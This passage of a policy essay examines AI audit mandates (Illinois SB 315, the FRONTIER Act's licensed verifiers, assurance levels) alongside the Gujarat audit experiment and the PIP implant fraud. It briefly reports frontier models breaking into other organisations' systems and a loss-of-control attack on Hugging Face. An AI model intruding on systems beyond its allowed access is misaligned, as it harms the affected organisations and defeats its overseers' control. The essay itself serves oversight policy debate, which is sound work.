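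The political objection has examples in both parties. Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* said that 15 "red-state" attorneys general wrote the August letter. One of them, Alabama's Steve Marshall, called the attack an "AI lab leak". Bonta, a Democrat, announced his suit under the headline *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that he promoted the suit in his newsletter six days later. He and Jennings also approved OpenAI's restructuring, so they have a reputation to protect when something goes wrong at the company.

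These incentives could lead an official to choose a famous defendant over a more dangerous one. OpenAI's complaint that California singled it out has some basis, since Anthropic's models also broke into other organisations' systems. But OpenAI's incident was larger and followed more warnings, and Bonta says his office is monitoring the rest of the industry. Republicans and Democrats have both pursued OpenAI, which makes a purely partisan motive less likely. A judge will examine the evidence before OpenAI has to pay anything, and voters can remove Bonta. METR, by contrast, has an incentive to keep a company's goodwill, and nobody outside METR can vote on its leadership.

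Congress could take these powers away. In 2025 it considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules. Bonta opposed the ban, which failed that July. A similar ban might leave ordinary consumer law intact, depending on its wording, but it would give companies a new argument against every state inquiry into an AI system. OpenAI would still be bound by its promises to California unless the ban also overrode such agreements.

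## Giving auditors a legal mandate

METR understands AI models but can't make a company show it anything. A state attorney general can demand a company's records but may not know which ones matter. Some legislators and researchers want to combine that expertise with legal power through laws that require AI companies to hire private auditors. Illinois has passed such a law, and a bill in Congress would go further.

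A legal mandate gives auditors access to an AI company. It still matters a great deal who chooses and pays them, and what they may do when they find something nobody asked them to look for.

### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 became law on 6 July 2026, and its audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, as Skadden reports. According to DLA Piper (2026), it is the only US AI law that requires a third-party audit, although Virginia has told officials to study the idea.

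An engrossed bill from the Illinois General Assembly requires each large frontier developer to hire a third party every year to check whether it has followed the bill's rules on frontier AI frameworks, including its own published framework. The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the company can hire a different auditor the next year if it dislikes the report.

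The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for her work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may forbid her to copy anything or take notes, and may require her to read the materials on its premises. The bill does not expressly let her interview staff or run a model, both of which METR considered essential for investigating the incidents of 2026.

The auditor's report goes to the company, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. They can request the report itself, but the company may redact that version too.

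The company writes the framework, so it decides much of what the auditor checks. She must also assess the company's internal controls, so she has some room to raise a problem that the framework overlooked. However, the bill doesn't require her to warn the state about a danger that breaks no rule. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, she could say whether OpenAI had followed its framework when staff noticed the early warnings, but possibly not until months later.

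### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would create *independent verification organisations* (IVOs), which are private auditors. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office says that CAISI would license IVOs and that every frontier developer with revenue above $500 million would have to retain one. An IVO would check whether the company followed its framework, as in Illinois, and also whether the framework was good enough.

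For three years, the draft would also have overridden state laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the House Democratic Commission on AI publicly opposed it within hours.

In July the sponsors turned the oversight provisions into a separate bill, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows the bill pending in committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that no AI bill had yet reached the House floor, and this one appears not to have had a vote there since. OpenAI supports the bill's audit requirement, which CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes as the first federal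 mandate of this kind that the company has backed.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require two kinds of audit. A *large* developer, defined as one that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had revenue above $50 million in that time, would need an annual compliance audit. This audit would be much like the one in Illinois, but with access to staff and systems as well as documents. A *very large* developer, which has spent at least $10 billion and had revenue above $5 billion, would also have to retain a licensed IVO to monitor it continuously and report at least every six months.

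The IVO would judge whether the company had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is as broad as many general powers, so an auditor could apply it to a danger nobody had listed. It is also very hard to apply, because there is no agreed way to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of mass casualties.

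The company would choose its IVO and presumably pay it. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules on funding and conflicts of interest. To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, which would be difficult if AI companies provided most of its income.

The IVO's rights of access would be much stronger than those METR and Redwood had at OpenAI. It could request access to any staff, systems and unredacted records it reasonably needed, and it would have to describe any material limits on that access in its report. A company that refused would risk a fine of up to $1 million a day. The IVO would send each report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, which would make it harder for the company to soften the findings first. The company could redact the public version, but the Under Secretary and the U.S. Attorney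 General could read the full report on request.

### What an IVO could do about a surprise

Each IVO would propose its own tests and methods when it applied for a licence, and explain how it would keep them up to date. The Under Secretary could revoke the licence if the methods became obsolete. This would prevent the company from writing its own tests without requiring Congress to write them.

An IVO would also have to report again within seven days if it concluded that new information had invalidated an earlier favourable finding. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The Commerce Department improvised a similar power against Anthropic in June, but this one would be designed for the purpose.

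The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, including after a "critical safety incident", which the bill defines more broadly than California, New York and Illinois do. Losing control of a frontier model would count even if nobody was hurt, so the attack on Hugging Face would very probably have qualified. The Under Secretary could then have sent an IVO to examine the six days that OpenAI kept out of METR and Redwood's investigation.

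The bill's weak point is enforcement of the IVO's recommendations. A company would have 14 days to describe how it planned to respond to them, and the IVO would then tell the Under Secretary whether it thought the plan was adequate. The bill sets no fine for rejecting the recommendations. It does call for rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might fill this gap, depending on how the Under Secretary interprets the phrase.

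An emergency order would force the company to act, but it requires an imminent catastrophic risk, and the bill defines catastrophic risk much as the state laws do. Many serious failures would not meet that standard. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet* argued that the June draft gave the government visibility but not control, since nothing in it would stop a company from releasing a model after a bad audit. The emergency power addresses this objection only for the most extreme dangers.

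The bill also lets the Under Secretary raise, but not lower, the computing and revenue thresholds that determine which companies it covers. If a smaller company learned to train dangerous models cheaply, only Congress could extend the rules to it.

### Assurance levels and evaluators inside the laboratory

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for auditors to verify companies' claims about safety and security using non-public information, and to examine the whole organisation, including how it uses models internally. These audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI.

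They also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, the auditor has more access, examines the company more broadly, and relies less on its word. They recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At level 4, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

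These levels would help with unforeseen misconduct because an auditor at level 1 may never see the records that show it. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free to change an audit's scope when new issues emerge, and to carry out new reviews after serious incidents. An audit's conclusions would expire once its main assumptions stopped being true.

| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, very large developers | *Frontier AI Auditing* proposal |
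|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The company | The company, from licensed IVOs | The company, under standard terms that discourage shopping around |
| Who pays | The company; the fee cannot depend on the result | Probably the company, under rules still to come | Calls for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the company |
| Access | Necessary materials | Necessary records, staff and systems | In proportion to the assurance level; can include model internals and training processes |
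| Who receives the findings | The company; the public and state officials get a redacted copy | The Under Secretary and the company together; the public gets a redacted copy | Directors and executives, sometimes regulators; the public gets a summary |
| A finding outside the checklist | May fit under internal controls; no duty to warn the state | Extra report within seven days; 72-hour referral if catastrophe is imminent | The auditor can widen the scope |

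Anthropic's leadership has made related proposals. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for developers to engage at least one qualified evaluator, who would publish a review of their risk reports. It also called on governments and industry to ensure that evaluators had enough funding and access. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further, outlining legislation that would require outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes these evaluators as having "employee-like access".

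Anthropic already gives a METR team similar access, but it does so voluntarily. A law could stop a company from withdrawing that access after an unwelcome finding.

An embedded evaluator seems especially well suited to detecting unforeseen misconduct because she can notice things without requesting them. One working alongside OpenAI's staff might have seen the same early warnings that they did. She would help much less if she needed the company's permission to tell anyone outside. A law creating the role should therefore let her go straight to the regulator and protect her from losing her job for doing so. The law would also have to address the risk that an evaluator who spends years among a company's employees comes to think as they do.

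### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat had for years used an arrangement much like the ones in Illinois and the FRONTIER Act. After a 1996 court order, polluting plants had to choose and pay approved private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution control board.

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the board over two years and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They studied 473 plants and randomly placed 233 of them in a reformed system, while the rest kept the old one. The reform had four parts:

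1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when the true figure was 59%. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the reformed system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems were more honest under the reformed one, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' character.

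The plants also cut their emissions modestly, by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. Honest reports probably had this effect because the board could punish severe violations, including by closing a plant.

An example with illustrative numbers shows why payment matters so much. Suppose an auditor has two AI clients, each worth 10 a year, and a client who gets a harsh report has a 50% chance of leaving. An honest but harsh report then costs her 5 a year on average. If she lies and the regulator catches her, she loses her licence and both clients, worth 20 a year. She therefore gains on average from lying if the chance of getting caught is below 25%. If a regulator assigned the clients, a harsh report would cost her nothing, and even a small chance of getting caught would give her a reason to tell the truth.

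The problem could be worse in AI than in Gujarat because there are only a few very large developers, and an IVO that lost one might lose a large share of its income. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues for a competitive market of licensed verifiers, and competition could well produce better methods. But if companies choose their own verifiers, the verifiers may also compete to be lenient, as Gujarat's auditors apparently did.

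The FRONTIER Act contains part of the Gujarat remedy. The Under Secretary could order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, and could revoke an IVO's licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The IVO would keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company failed to make, which gives it a good reason to report problems in writing. But the new assessments are optional, whereas Gujarat's auditors knew that engineers would recheck a random sample. The bill also leaves out random assignment and central payment. Because it requires each company to retain an IVO, random assignment would be difficult to introduce by regulation.

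The experiment has limits as a guide to AI. It tested the reforms as a package, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Chimney emissions are also easier to recheck than an AI company's safeguards, because two honest auditors may disagree about whether safeguards are adequate. Repeat checks would work best on factual claims, such as whether a monitoring tool was switched on or whether a set of transcripts was complete. For example, a second auditor could have repeated METR and Redwood's test of OpenAI's transcripts.

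### The certifier that missed the PIP fraud

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. It filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. French regulators discovered the fraud in 2010.

European law had required PIP to have its quality system assessed by a *notified body*, a private certifier that a government has approved. PIP hired a German company in the TÜV Rheinland group. Between 1998 and 2008 the certifier visited PIP eight times, always with advance notice, and PIP hid the industrial silicone from it. The certifier never examined PIP's business records or tested the implants.

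Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued the certifier, arguing that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that the company was not using the approved gel. The German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the certifier's duties were, and the Court answered in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* in February 2017.

The Court held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But once the body had evidence that a device might not comply with the law, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The Court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, and that national law determines when a patient can claim damages from one.

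Schmitt lost her case in Germany's Federal Court of Justice that June because the court saw no evidence that should have alerted the certifier. The French litigation took longer and reached the opposite result. A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, but an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that decision in 2015. France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018 and sent the case to Paris, where the Court of Appeal held in May 2021 that the certifier had been negligent and had to compensate victims. Disputes over other claims and the amounts of compensation continued.

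TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it too, and that its job was to assess PIP's quality system, not the implants. The case illustrates the checklist problem, in which a certifier can carry out every required step and still miss a fraud that an ordinary invoice would reveal. The European Union later required unannounced visits at least once every five years.

The Court's rule is a useful model for AI audits because it keeps routine checks limited but widens the auditor's duty when something looks wrong. The FRONTIER Act's duty to file an extra report is weaker in one respect, because it starts when the IVO "determines" that an earlier finding is no longer valid. An IVO that avoids looking closely may therefore never have to report. Congress could instead make the duty start when the IVO has evidence that a finding may be wrong, and require the IVO to investigate. But the two countries'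 courts reached different results over the same certifier, so even that wording would leave room for argument about what counts as evidence.

### Liability and false reassurance

The FRONTIER Act would also make it very difficult to bring a case like the French one. A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over losses from a catastrophic risk in a model it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Proving negligence, the basis of the Paris judgment, would not be enough.

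Some protection from liability seems reasonable for auditors. A catastrophe under the bill can mean more than $1 billion of damage, which could bankrupt almost any auditor, and insurers might refuse to cover the risk. Few organisations would then apply for a licence. But victims' lawsuits give an auditor a reason to be careful that doesn't depend on the regulator's vigilance or the company's goodwill. Brundage and colleagues favour narrower protection that avoids a liability gap and covers only auditors who follow established best practices. A cap on damages might also work, since it would keep auditors in business without entirely excusing their negligence.

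An audit can also make the public less safe if it leads people to trust a company more than the evidence warrants. PIP's certification probably reassured surgeons who had no means of testing the gel. Publishing an assurance level, as Brundage and colleagues propose, would reduce this danger, but a company could still advertise that it had "passed an independent audit" and put the level in the small print. A law could require the company to state the level and the main limits on the auditor's access wherever it mentions the result.

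### Finding enough auditors

All these proposals assume that enough qualified auditors will exist, but AI companies want to hire the same people. Brundage and colleagues accept that the field must grow quickly without lowering its standards. They propose accreditation and a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one Congress created for accounting firms after the Enron scandal.

The FRONTIER Act gives the IVO market time to develop. Companies would have to retain an IVO starting a year after the Under Secretary had licensed one with room for clients, and IVOs could subcontract specialist work. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether there were enough IVOs and how independent they were. These provisions are sensible, but a shortage of IVOs would delay audits and could leave a company with only one or two to choose from. The Under Secretary might then hesitate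 to revoke a bad auditor's licence because no one else could do the work.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a different framework, suggests that the government could do the assessments itself. Because there are only about five leading developers, this might be faster than building a private industry from nothing. Fathom replies that governments can't keep up with the technology. AISI's work suggests that a government institute can attract experts, but the political pressure on CAISI is a reason not to depend on a single public body.

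The Gujarat experiment points to a compromise. The regulator could collect a fee from each developer, assign a private auditor, and pay a second auditor to repeat some of the work. Auditors would then not need to please the companies to get more work. The arrangement would make better use of existing auditors, though it would not add any. With so few auditors, the assignments could not be very random, and the regulator would have to exclude anyone with a conflict of interest. Brundage's coauthors include several people from METR and other groups that assess AI companies, which stand to gain from an audit mandate and may prefer to choose their own clients.

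Better incentives would not help an auditor if the evidence is already gone. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues that oversight under the FRONTIER Act would begin too late without records made at the time of the events. The bill's verification rules require companies and IVOs to keep assessment reports and supporting materials for five years, but not to log everything that AI agents do. A licence would not have helped METR and Redwood recover the activity that resets had erased at OpenAI.
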